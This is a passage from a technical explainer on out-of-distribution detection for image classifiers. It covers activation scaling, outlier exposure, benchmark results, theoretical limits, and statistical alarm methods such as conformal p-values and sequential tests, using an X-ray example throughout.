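4. Multiply the remaining features by exp(s₁ / s₂).
5. Pass the result to the last layer and compute the energy.

If ASH removes the smallest 60% of the earlier features (0, 1, 1, 3, 5), s₁ is 10, s₂ is 8 and the multiplier is exp(1.25), or about 3.5, which gives (0, 0, 0, 10.5, 17.5). An image with the features (0, 0, 0, 3, 5) has the same two strong features, but its multiplier is exp(1), or about 2.7. ASH deletes the small features but still uses them to set the multiplier, so the first image, whose features are higher on average, gets a larger one.

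Djurisic and colleagues tested these methods on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The average AUROC over four collections of unfamiliar images was 86.2% for energy alone, 93.0% with ReAct and 95.1% with ASH-S. A version of ASH that only removed features reached 89.0%, so the multiplier seemed to matter more than the removal. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, analysed the two steps separately and found that ASH did worse than the multiplier alone. Their method, SCALE, keeps the small features and multiplies every feature.

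Altered features can also change the network's diagnosis. Djurisic and colleagues report that ReAct lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 73.8% when the classifier also used the clipped features, while ASH had little effect. Developers can avoid the loss by computing the logits twice, from the original features for the diagnosis and from the altered ones for the alarm.

### Training with examples of outliers

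All these scores come from a network that has seen only normal images. Outlier exposure adds images from outside its classes to the training. Hendrycks and colleagues minimise the loss

L = E_in[−log p(y | x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ_c log p(c | x′)]

The first term is the usual classification loss, averaged over normal images x with correct classes y. The second term, averaged over outliers x′, compares the network's prediction with an even split among the K classes, and λ sets this term's weight. The experiments used λ = 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

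Suppose film A, with logits (4, 1, 0), is one of the outliers. The logarithms of its three probabilities are −0.07, −3.07 and −4.07, so the second term is 2.40 before multiplication by λ. If training moved the probabilities to one third each, the term would fall to its minimum of 1.10. The outliers need no labels because they all have the same target.

Researchers hope that a network trained to be unsure about some outliers will also be unsure about others. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks this way on a varied set of web images and tested them on different collections. For a CIFAR-10 network, the confidence detector's AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, it rose from 64.9% to 92.2%. A network for house numbers learned to flag emojis, although its training outliers were natural photographs. The choice of outliers matters, because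 when the researchers used images distorted with noise, the network memorised the look of the noise and became no better at detecting anything else.

Developers can also train the energy directly. Liu and colleagues replace the second term with

max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))²

Energy-based fine-tuning penalises normal images with an energy above m_in and outliers with an energy below m_out. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network missed 3.3% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal ones, compared with 8.5% after ordinary outlier exposure. Both methods require retraining, and outlier exposure can reduce accuracy on altered images of the known classes.

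### Comparing an image with text labels

A vision-language model does not need a fixed set of classes. CLIP, for example, learned from captioned images to turn pictures and text into vectors, so that a picture lies close to text that describes it. To classify a photograph, a user writes a label for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the label whose vector is most similar to the photograph's.

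An OOD detector can treat these similarities as logits. Suppose the labels are dog, cat and horse, and a photograph of a dog has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.24. Multiplying these by 100, as is common, and applying softmax gives a top probability of 99%. A photograph of a car with similarities of 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20 gets only 67%, so a confidence detector would rate it as more unusual. But the detector has the same weakness here as with films A and B, because a photograph with similarities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.14 would also get 99% despite matching every label poorly.

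For such a model, an input is unfamiliar if it is unlike every label on the list, even if it resembles the training data. CLIP's training data may include many cars, but a car is still OOD if the list contains only three animals. Users can therefore change what counts as OOD by editing the list, without retraining.

Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with a network of the same type trained on ImageNet-1K. CLIP was substantially better at detecting images very different from ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes, but results were mixed for images similar to them. Most existing detectors did not work with CLIP, and the only one designed for it was in effect the confidence detector. Zhang and colleagues therefore thought it was too early to draw conclusions.

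### Near and far test images

A detector's performance depends heavily on how much the test inputs differ from the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on newspaper text to label each word's part of speech. The confidence detector had an AUROC of 80% for words from tweets but only 61% for words from blogs, which are written more like newspapers. Researchers call out-of-distribution inputs near-OOD if they resemble the training data and far-OOD if they are very different from it.

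For CIFAR-10, whose classes include birds and trucks, Zhang and colleagues classify photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. ImageNet-1K has so many classes that they could not separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped the test collections by how difficult they were for detectors. Near-OOD scores on ImageNet are therefore lower than far-OOD scores partly because the harder collections were labelled near.

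OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark, covers about 40 methods. The table gives the AUROC of six scores that need no retraining. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the ResNet-50 used for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
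| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

None of these six methods was best on every benchmark. ASH was the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score was the best on CIFAR-10, but on near-OOD images for ImageNet it did worse than simple confidence, and the Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance.

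Some of these results are much worse than the original papers reported. Djurisic and colleagues gave ASH-S an average AUROC of 96.6% on CIFAR-10, but they used a different network and different test images, including a collection that Zhang and colleagues excluded because visible artefacts made its images trivial to detect. Easier images probably don't explain the whole gap, and the network probably mattered too, because the confidence detector did only slightly better in the original tests than in the benchmark.

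The Mahalanobis method had also looked stronger in earlier tests. Lee and colleagues modified it by slightly altering each input and combining distances from several layers of the network. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images, these changes raised the share of house-number images detected from 54.5% to 96.4%. However, Zhang and colleagues list Lee and colleagues among those who tuned their settings on test images. In the benchmark, which used separate images for tuning, the modified version did worse than the plain distance, with an AUROC of 60.4% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10.

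Outlier exposure helped most when the training outliers resembled the test images. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it raised the confidence detector's AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3% on near-OOD images, some of which came from a collection similar to the outliers. The gain on far-OOD images was smaller, from 77.8% to 81.4%. For a set of 200 ImageNet classes, AUROC on far-OOD images fell slightly, from 90.1% to 89.0%. The benchmark did not test outlier exposure on all 1,000 ImageNet classes because outliers that did not overlap with the test images were hard to find.

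### Results in 2025 and 2026

In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) compared 12 methods on the same ImageNet test collections. They used a ResNet-50 and two transformers, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. The table averages their AUROC results over the near and far collections for the ResNet-50 and one transformer, ViT-B/16. Their figures for maximum softmax and ASH on ResNet-50 match those of OpenOOD v1.5, so comparing their results with the 2023 results is fairly safe.

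| Method | ResNet-50 near | ResNet-50 far | ViT-B/16 near | ViT-B/16 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% | 86.0% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% | 53.2% | 51.6% |
| SCALE | 81.4% | 96.5% | 58.9% | 75.0% |
| AdaScale | 84.4% | 97.3% | 74.0% | 88.1% |
| RMDS++ | 77.6% | 90.4% | 81.0% | 92.8% |
| Vendi Novelty Score | 79.1% | 96.1% | 79.6% | 92.7% |

AdaScale, a 2025 method, had the best results on ResNet-50. It scored 84.4% on near-OOD detection with an ordinary network, while the highest score in the 2023 benchmark was 82.2% and required both ASH and a network trained on altered images. AdaScale builds on SCALE but sets how strongly to scale the features separately for each image. It does this by making small changes to the image based on the network's gradients, which measure how its outputs respond to each pixel. Because of this extra computation, it takes 2.5 milliseconds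 per image, compared with about 0.6 for a method that uses only the logits.

AdaScale's advantage did not carry over to the transformer, and ASH performed roughly at chance. The argument for scaling depends on familiar images having higher average feature values than unfamiliar ones, and Pasarkar and Dieng point out that this need not hold for transformers. A transformer's final features can also be negative, so the ratio s₁ / s₂ in ASH no longer measures how much of the total comes from the strong features.

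RMDS++, also from 2025, improves on the Mahalanobis distance. It first divides each feature vector by its length, as the nearest-neighbour method does. It then subtracts the distance between the image and the training set as a whole, which removes whatever makes the image unusual for every class. On ResNet-50, the plain Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 55.4% for near images and 74.3% for far images in the 2023 benchmark. An earlier method that used only the subtraction reached 77.0% and 86.4% on the same benchmark, so the subtraction accounts for nearly all of the gain on near images, and dividing by length mainly helped with far images.

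The Vendi Novelty Score, which Pasarkar and Dieng introduced, measures how much a new image would add to the variety within each class. For each class c, the method finds the main direction of the training images' feature vectors. Let a_c(x) be the squared cosine of the angle between a new image's features and this direction, and let λ_c be the average of the same quantity over the class's training images. For a large class, the novelty is approximately

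2 − 2a_c(x) / λ_c

If λ_c is 0.8, an image with a squared cosine of 0.8 has a novelty of 0, because it fits the class as well as a typical training image. An image with a squared cosine of 0.2 has a novelty of 1.5. The detector then adds up the novelties for the most probable classes, giving more weight to classes with higher predicted probabilities. It can also subtract a similar measure of novelty for the whole training set.

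Much of the result on ResNet-50 comes from combining the classifier's probabilities with its features. When Pasarkar and Dieng used the smallest class novelty without the probabilities, the average AUROC over the five test collections fell from 89.3% to 85.0%. On ViT-B/16 it fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The score worked about as well with 1% of the training images as with all of them, and it took about 0.8 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 65 milliseconds for RMDS++.

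The Vendi Novelty Score had the highest AUROC of the 12 methods when averaged over all three networks (88.5%), followed by RMDS++ (86.8%) and AdaScale (85.7%). Near-OOD images remained difficult. On the hardest collection, 49,000 photographs from 980 classes outside ImageNet-1K, AdaScale reached 81.7% with ResNet-50, and no method exceeded 74% with ViT-B/16.

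## What the outlier scores cannot tell

A network can learn to tell cars from trucks without learning what a dog looks like. It may then classify a dog as a truck with high confidence if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Li and colleagues use this example to argue that better formulas cannot fix most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, because their scores don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, while scores based on logits or probabilities measure uncertainty about which known label to assign.

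### Features that a classifier never learned

In a small demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

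To estimate how well any feature-based detector could perform, Li and colleagues built an "oracle" for each of four networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both normal and OOD images, which is impossible for a real detector because its developers don't have the OOD images. They treat the oracle's error, 1 − AUROC, as a lower limit on the error of any detector that uses the same features. The hardest test set was from *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) and contains images of new classes that otherwise look much like ImageNet-1K. On this set, the limit was still above 5% for the largest model in a later comparison, a version of the broadly pretrained DINOv2.

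Some outlier scores could in principle do better than the oracle. The oracle is a linear classifier, which draws one flat boundary through the feature space, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores draw curved boundaries that might separate images a flat one cannot. In practice, however, the best of six standard scores always did worse than the oracle.

Much of that gap came from features irrelevant to those outliers. When the researchers used the OOD images to choose which main directions of variation to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the choice did not carry over from one kind of outlier to another. Directions that helped a transformer detect ImageNet-OOD images made it worse at detecting both textures and photographs of plants and animals. A hospital could therefore pick the right features only if it already knew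 roughly what the unknown disease would look like.

### Uncertainty about the label

Some normal images should also get low confidence, such as a photograph that shows objects from several known classes. Logit-based scores separated such photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were also as confident about outlier pictures of striped textures as about normal images, so confidence scores separated the two little better than chance.

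Li and colleagues then tested 14 models on three OOD collections, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images. The confidence detector missed 66.5% of OOD images on average, and three other logit-based scores each missed more than 60%. On ImageNet-OOD, the confidence detector's miss rate ranged from 83.2% for a small network to 56.2% for the largest DINOv2 model.

A detector that guessed at random would miss 95% of outliers at such a threshold, and some results outside image classification are close to that. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. All four scores missed at least 95% of sentence pairs from a collection based on image captions. But those pairs need the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have judged many of them correctly. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties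 of materials, five detectors had average FPR@95 values between 92.8% and 94.7%.

Several common remedies, including outlier exposure, also depend on what the outliers look like. Another is to add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like the known classes.

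Another remedy is to measure uncertainty about a model's parameters, for example by comparing several networks trained on the same data. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, but more data about known classes does not stop new ones from appearing. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, detection worsened as training data increased.

### Why an accurate density model is not enough

A generative model that estimates the density p(x) of normal data may seem to answer the right question, since a low density means that such inputs were rare in training. But the odds that x is an outlier depend on two densities. By Bayes' rule, they are proportional to

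p(x | OOD) / p(x)

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional example. Normal data follow N(0, 1), a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and outliers follow N(2, 1), the same curve centred on 2. The table compares three possible inputs.

| x | Density of normal data | Density of outliers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.14 |
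| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.4 |

Suppose the normal data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and the outliers follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the normal data gives x = −2 and x = 2 the same score. Yet 2 is 7.4 times as likely among the outliers as among the normal data, while −2 hardly ever occurs among the outliers. Ranking inputs by their density under the normal data gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them by x, which gives the same order as the ratio of outlier density to normal density, raises the AUROC to 92.1%.

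Suppose the developers model the normal data as N(μ, 1) and can choose μ. The most accurate choice is μ = 0, but detection improves as μ falls towards minus infinity, because the ranking comes closer to ordering inputs by x. With μ = −1, the AUROC is already 91.9%. Lowering μ helps only because the outliers are centred on 2. If they were centred on −2, the model with μ = −1 would do no better than chance, while the model with μ = 0 would still reach 85.5%. Developers who do not know where the outliers will be can therefore reasonably choose an accurate density model, although it is not the best detector for either case.

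Larger models show the same conflict. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to the features of an ImageNet network, and detection steadily improved as they deliberately made the density model less accurate. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet-1K did badly at detecting textures as outliers, which it could often reconstruct from noisy copies without having trained on them.

Outlier scores also depend on how finely the model divides its categories. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks each breed's frequency will rate a typical dog as 100 times as unusual as a typical cat, which doesn't help someone looking for animals that are neither.

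In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik agree that density alone fails, and argue that the ratio of two densities is a principled score rather than an ad hoc fix. But developers must supply the density of the outliers. If they assume that outliers are spread evenly over all possible inputs, the ratio ranks inputs exactly as the density p(x) alone does.

### What normal data alone can teach

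*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies mathematically how well an algorithm can detect outliers without having seen examples of them. The algorithm receives labelled normal data, then faces a mixture of normal data and outliers in unknown proportions. The paper calls out-of-distribution (OOD) detection learnable if one algorithm can get as close as desired to the lowest error its class of models allows. The algorithm must do this for every pair of normal and outlier distributions under consideration, at a rate that does not depend on the pair.

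This is impossible if the two distributions overlap and the class of models includes some that make practically no errors on normal data and some, possibly different ones, that make practically none on outliers. A model that flags everything meets the requirement for outliers.

Suppose a faint shadow appears on 10% of normal films and 40% of films of an unknown disease, and the X-ray network handles all other films correctly. If 5% of new films show the disease, flagging every shadow causes errors on 9.5% of films, while accepting every shadow causes errors on 2%. If half of the new films show the disease, flagging causes errors on 5% and accepting on 20%. The better choice depends on how common the disease is, and the training films contain no information about that.

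*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on how common outliers are. If every pair of normal and outlier distributions is possible, no algorithm can succeed once its class of scores includes two that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. In the one-dimensional example, a detector that knew whether outliers were centred on 2 or on −2 could reach an AUROC of 92.1% in either case. No single ranking averages more than 85.5% over the two cases, and a detector cannot learn from normal data which case applies.

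Removing the overlap does not always help. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable across all non-overlapping distributions when three conditions hold:

- For every possible input, at least one model in the class would flag it.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a model in the class can accept as normal.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can divide into normal and OOD in every possible way.

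In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable across all non-overlapping distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital films meet this condition because each has a limited number of pixels and brightness levels, but there are so many possible films that no hospital could collect enough to benefit.

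If inputs are bounded and only a finite number of normal distributions are possible, detection is learnable if and only if each normal distribution has a single model that does nearly as well as possible on the normal data and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when outlying images clearly differ from the normal ones in both label and style, but that nobody should expect a universal detection algorithm.

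Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relax the definition of learnability in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They call detection uniformly learnable if a sample size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution under consideration. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always produces a good detector but may need far more data for some distributions than for others. They study cases in which some detector could make no errors, and their results depend on what developers can assume.

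| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data and outliers do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance separates them | Yes | If the normal data fit within a known width |
| No overlap, and the density of one of them changes only gradually, within known limits | Yes | If the normal data fit within a known width |
| No overlap, and the normal data fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
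| The same, and the normal data have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The algorithm for the second row requires that no outlier lie within a distance τ of normal data. It accepts every input within τ of a training example and flags the rest, so it never misses an outlier, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the normal region. A nearest-neighbour score works in much the same way. The guarantee holds only if there is a gap between outliers and normal data, and the network that confused dogs with cats had no such gap in its features.

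Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever an error-free detector exists. Their counterexample uses detectors that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. This class has a VC dimension of 1, but no finite set of normal examples is enough to identify which number to exclude. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap.

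Li and colleagues call for methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. These theorems also limit how far that request can be met, because normal data alone cannot determine that probability, and any such method has to add assumptions about the outliers. Scores based on distance or confidence make such assumptions implicitly, so in practice it matters how often those assumptions hold.

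### A reply, and errors in the tests themselves

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, replies directly to the critique and calls the two findings complementary. The study's detector for scanned documents at first had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance. The low score came from a mistake in the test rather than a basic failure of detection. Office memos were labelled OOD, although the model had trained on them and the detector had used them as examples of normal data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

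The corrected tests still showed a gap like the one Li and colleagues had found. Across 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled outliers reached AUROCs between 87% and 100%, and no detector without such labels matched it. The gap was often moderate, though. When Balachandran held out each of four document classes in turn, the Mahalanobis distance reached 86% to 94%, compared with 96% to 99% for the classifier with labels.

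Mislabelled test images can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that cleaning 11 older OOD collections cut the average share of OOD images missed from 22.6% to 12.2%. Both rates are far below the 60% or more that Li and colleagues measured for confidence scores, partly because they come from the best of 21 detectors for each collection, a choice a hospital could not make in advance.

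Even with that advantage, new classes can remain very hard to detect. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also introduces a test set of out-of-distribution images found in ImageNet-1K's own validation set. The model that did best on other collections missed an average of 21.2% of the images in those collections, but 65.0% in this one. No combination of model and detector missed fewer than 64.4%.

### Altered images and new classes

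ImageNet-OOD was an earlier attempt to improve the tests. Many older collections differ from ImageNet-1K in style and source as well as in class. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues took their images from the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K was drawn. They removed classes that overlapped in meaning with known ones and left out living things, whose categories are inconsistent. They then spent 26 hours checking the rest by hand, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

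They compared these images with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, such as paintings and cartoons. To make the comparison fair, they used a separate network to measure how far each image was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K. At similar distances, newer detectors such as energy and ReAct flagged the restyled images more readily than the new classes. In one case, the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. ReAct had rated the original photograph as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but it rated the zoomed-in version as more normal than only 61%.

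Yang and colleagues also ran the detectors on networks with random parameters. These networks have learned nothing, so the detectors should not rate any image as more unusual than another. But they rated blurred images as unusual and noisy ones as normal, and detected new classes at about chance level. Some of their sensitivity to altered images therefore seems to come from the images' basic visual properties and the network's structure, rather than from anything the network learned.

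The table shows average AUROCs over 13 networks, all convolutional, so the results may not hold for transformers. The first two columns show how well each score detects new classes. OpenImage-O is an older collection from a different source. The last column shows how well each score detects the classifier's errors.

| Score | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Errors, ImageNet-OOD |
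|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.6% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM (features and logits) | 88.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 81.0% |

ASH beat simple confidence by 5.5 percentage points on OpenImage-O but did slightly worse on ImageNet-OOD. Much of its apparent advantage in recognising new classes may therefore have come from differences between the image sources.

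### Flagging errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

For the last column, a detector had to flag every image the classifier got wrong, which includes misclassified images of known classes and all images of new classes. Simple confidence was the best score for this task in every comparison Yang and colleagues made.

They explain the reversal by comparing how confidence and the largest logit rank images. The two scores rank images of new classes almost identically. The largest logit looks better at detecting new classes mainly because it gives more normal scores to images of known classes that the classifier mislabels. That helps if the aim is to find new classes, but it hides the mislabeled images that a safety monitor should catch.

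*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that monitors in safety-critical systems should flag errors, because their purpose is to stop wrong outputs before they cause harm. If the X-ray network misreads an ordinary film, the monitor should raise an alarm, but even a perfect OOD detector would not raise one because the film is in-distribution.

Detecting new classes is useful because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it helps developers collect data on those classes and build systems that learn them. New classes are also a more stable target than the model's errors, because whether a class is new depends on the list of known classes, while the set of errors changes whenever developers retrain the model.

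A detector can score poorly on a test of OOD detection and still be useful for catching errors. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes a system in which one model finds and names objects in a picture and a second model checks each detection. The system flags any detection that the second model does not confirm, including known objects that the first model misnamed and places where there is no object. Such a test can count these flags as false alarms, but a user who wants to catch errors would want them.

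Users also cannot tell from most scores which kind of problem has occurred. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared detectors' scores for several kinds of unfamiliar image, including flipped photographs, deliberately manipulated ones, butterflies and handwritten digits. The detectors separated each kind from normal CIFAR-10 images with a high AUROC, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. Even a network trained to identify the kind of image from its scores was much less accurate than the detectors were at separating unfamiliar images from normal ones.

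## Turning scores into alarms on a stream of inputs

A hospital can use ordinary films to set an alarm threshold that limits how often the detector raises a false alarm, even though it has no films of a future disease.

### Setting the threshold

The simplest method is to score some normal films that were not used to train the network or the detector. If the hospital accepts false alarms on about 5% of normal films, it sets the threshold so that 5% of these calibration films score above it.

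A conformal p-value makes the same comparison separately for each new film. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse what this comparison guarantees. With n calibration films, and a score s(x) that is higher for more unusual films, the p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration films that score at least s(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 99 calibration films and two of them score at least as high as the new one. The p-value is then 3/100, or 0.03, so a rule that flags p-values of 0.05 or less would flag the new film. If the new film comes from the same distribution as the calibration films, and all the films are independent, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the 100. The rule therefore flags such a film at most 5% of the time. This limit holds for any score, even a useless one, because it covers only false alarms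 and not missed outliers.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected, and a single hospital has only one. With 99 calibration films, roughly two-thirds of hospitals would have a true false-alarm rate between 3% and 7%. With 999 films, the same share would fall between 4.3% and 5.7%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but using them can mean missing more outliers. Neither guarantee holds after a hospital changes scanners, because the old calibration films no longer represent ordinary films. The false-alarm rate may then rise far above 5% until staff collect new calibration films.

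### How many alarms are right

A detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 films are outliers, all from patients with an unknown disease. The detector accepts 95% of normal films and catches 40% of the outliers, slightly more than Li and colleagues caught with the confidence scores they tested. The table compares this case with one where 10% of the films are outliers.

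| | 1% outliers | 10% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers flagged | 40 of 100 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Normal films flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 450 of 9,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 7.5% | 47% |

The detector is equally good in both cases. Only the number of outliers differs, and a hospital rarely knows that number in advance.

A hospital can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are wrong, instead of limiting false alarms among normal films. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of m films from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, where α is the permitted share of wrong alarms, and flags the first k films. Bates and colleagues proved that, with conformal p-values, this procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below α on average.

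Keeping wrong alarms to at most 10% of all alarms requires a much stricter threshold. To flag 40 of the 10,000 films, the detector has to give all 40 a p-value of 0.0004 or less. That requires at least 2,499 calibration films, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration films. Probably few of the 40 outliers in the table would pass, because they only had to reach 0.05.

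### Shifts that appear only in a group

Suppose a new scanner raises every film's score slightly. No single film looks odd, but 10% of normal films now exceed the threshold instead of 5%. Among 20 films, the hospital would expect two alarms instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 400 films, it would expect 40 instead of 20, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 30.

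Fisher's method pools the p-values of a whole window of films into one test by adding up their logarithms. It assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values computed from one calibration set are not, because if the calibration films happen to have low scores, every new film looks a little too unusual. Bates and colleagues calculated that when the window is three times as large as a large calibration set, a Fisher test meant to give 5% false alarms gives 20.5%. A corrected threshold removes the excess false alarms.

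A two-sample test avoids p-values for single films and compares the window directly with a reference set. One common version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a measure of how similar two films are, based for example on their features or the network's outputs. Its square is

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the window) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

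If the three averages are 0.62, 0.66 and 0.58, the result is 0.12. To check whether 0.12 is large, the hospital can mix the two sets, split them at random 999 times and recompute the value each time. If eight random splits give 0.12 or more, the p-value is 9/1,000, or 0.009, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The test responds to any change the similarity measure can detect, including changes that don't make the network perform worse.

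### Tests that staff can check at any time

A hospital would want to repeat such a test every week, but repeating it breaks its guarantee. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated the problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using a standard statistical bound that should fail 10% of the time. Its failure rate was 10% when they checked it once, but quickly rose higher when they rechecked it as data arrived. Dividing the permitted 10% among all the checks restores the guarantee but makes real shifts harder to detect.

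A sequential test allows a check after every film. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one kind as a gambler betting that the data have changed. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each film's p-value before seeing it. A bet on small p-values multiplies the money by 1.5 − p. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the multiplier averages 1 and the gambler cannot expect a profit. A large profit is therefore evidence of a shift.

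| Film | p-value | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2.90 |

The third film looks ordinary and weakens the evidence of a shift, but the money still nearly triples over five films. Without a shift, the probability of ever reaching c times the starting money is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false, however often staff check. If each later film had a p-value of 0.2, the money would pass 20 units after eight more films.

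This test also needs independent p-values. Adding each film to the comparison set after scoring it, and breaking ties at random, makes them independent as long as the order of the films carries no information. Several films in a row from the same patient would violate that condition. In practice the gambler also spreads the money over several bets, including one on large p-values, and moves it among them based on the p-values so far.

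Hospitals that can tolerate an occasional false alarm can detect shifts sooner with the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. It in effect starts a new gambler at every film and adds up their profits, and it guarantees only a minimum average time before a false alarm. When Prinster and colleagues set that minimum at 20,000 inputs, the procedure detected shifts in three datasets about 12% to 18% sooner than a test with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

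### Harmless and harmful shifts

All these tests look for change, but many changes leave a model's accuracy intact. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that alarms should depend on whether the error rate has risen. Their method tracks the errors of a fixed model as correct labels arrive, either immediately or after a delay:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled data from before release, and compute an upper bound on the true rate.
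2. Choose a tolerance, the increase in error that users will accept.
3. After each new label, compute a lower bound on the average error rate since release, using a bound that stays valid however often it is checked.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

Suppose the X-ray network misread 10% of 1,000 films before release, which gives an upper bound of 12.5% on its error rate. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm threshold is 17.5%. At the second hospital the network misreads 24% of the first 200 films, but with so few films the lower bound is only 15%. After 400 films the error rate is still 24%, but the lower bound has risen to 18%, so the alarm goes off. The method makes no assumption about the kind of shift, so it can also detect a changed diagnostic criterion, provided the new labels follow that criterion.

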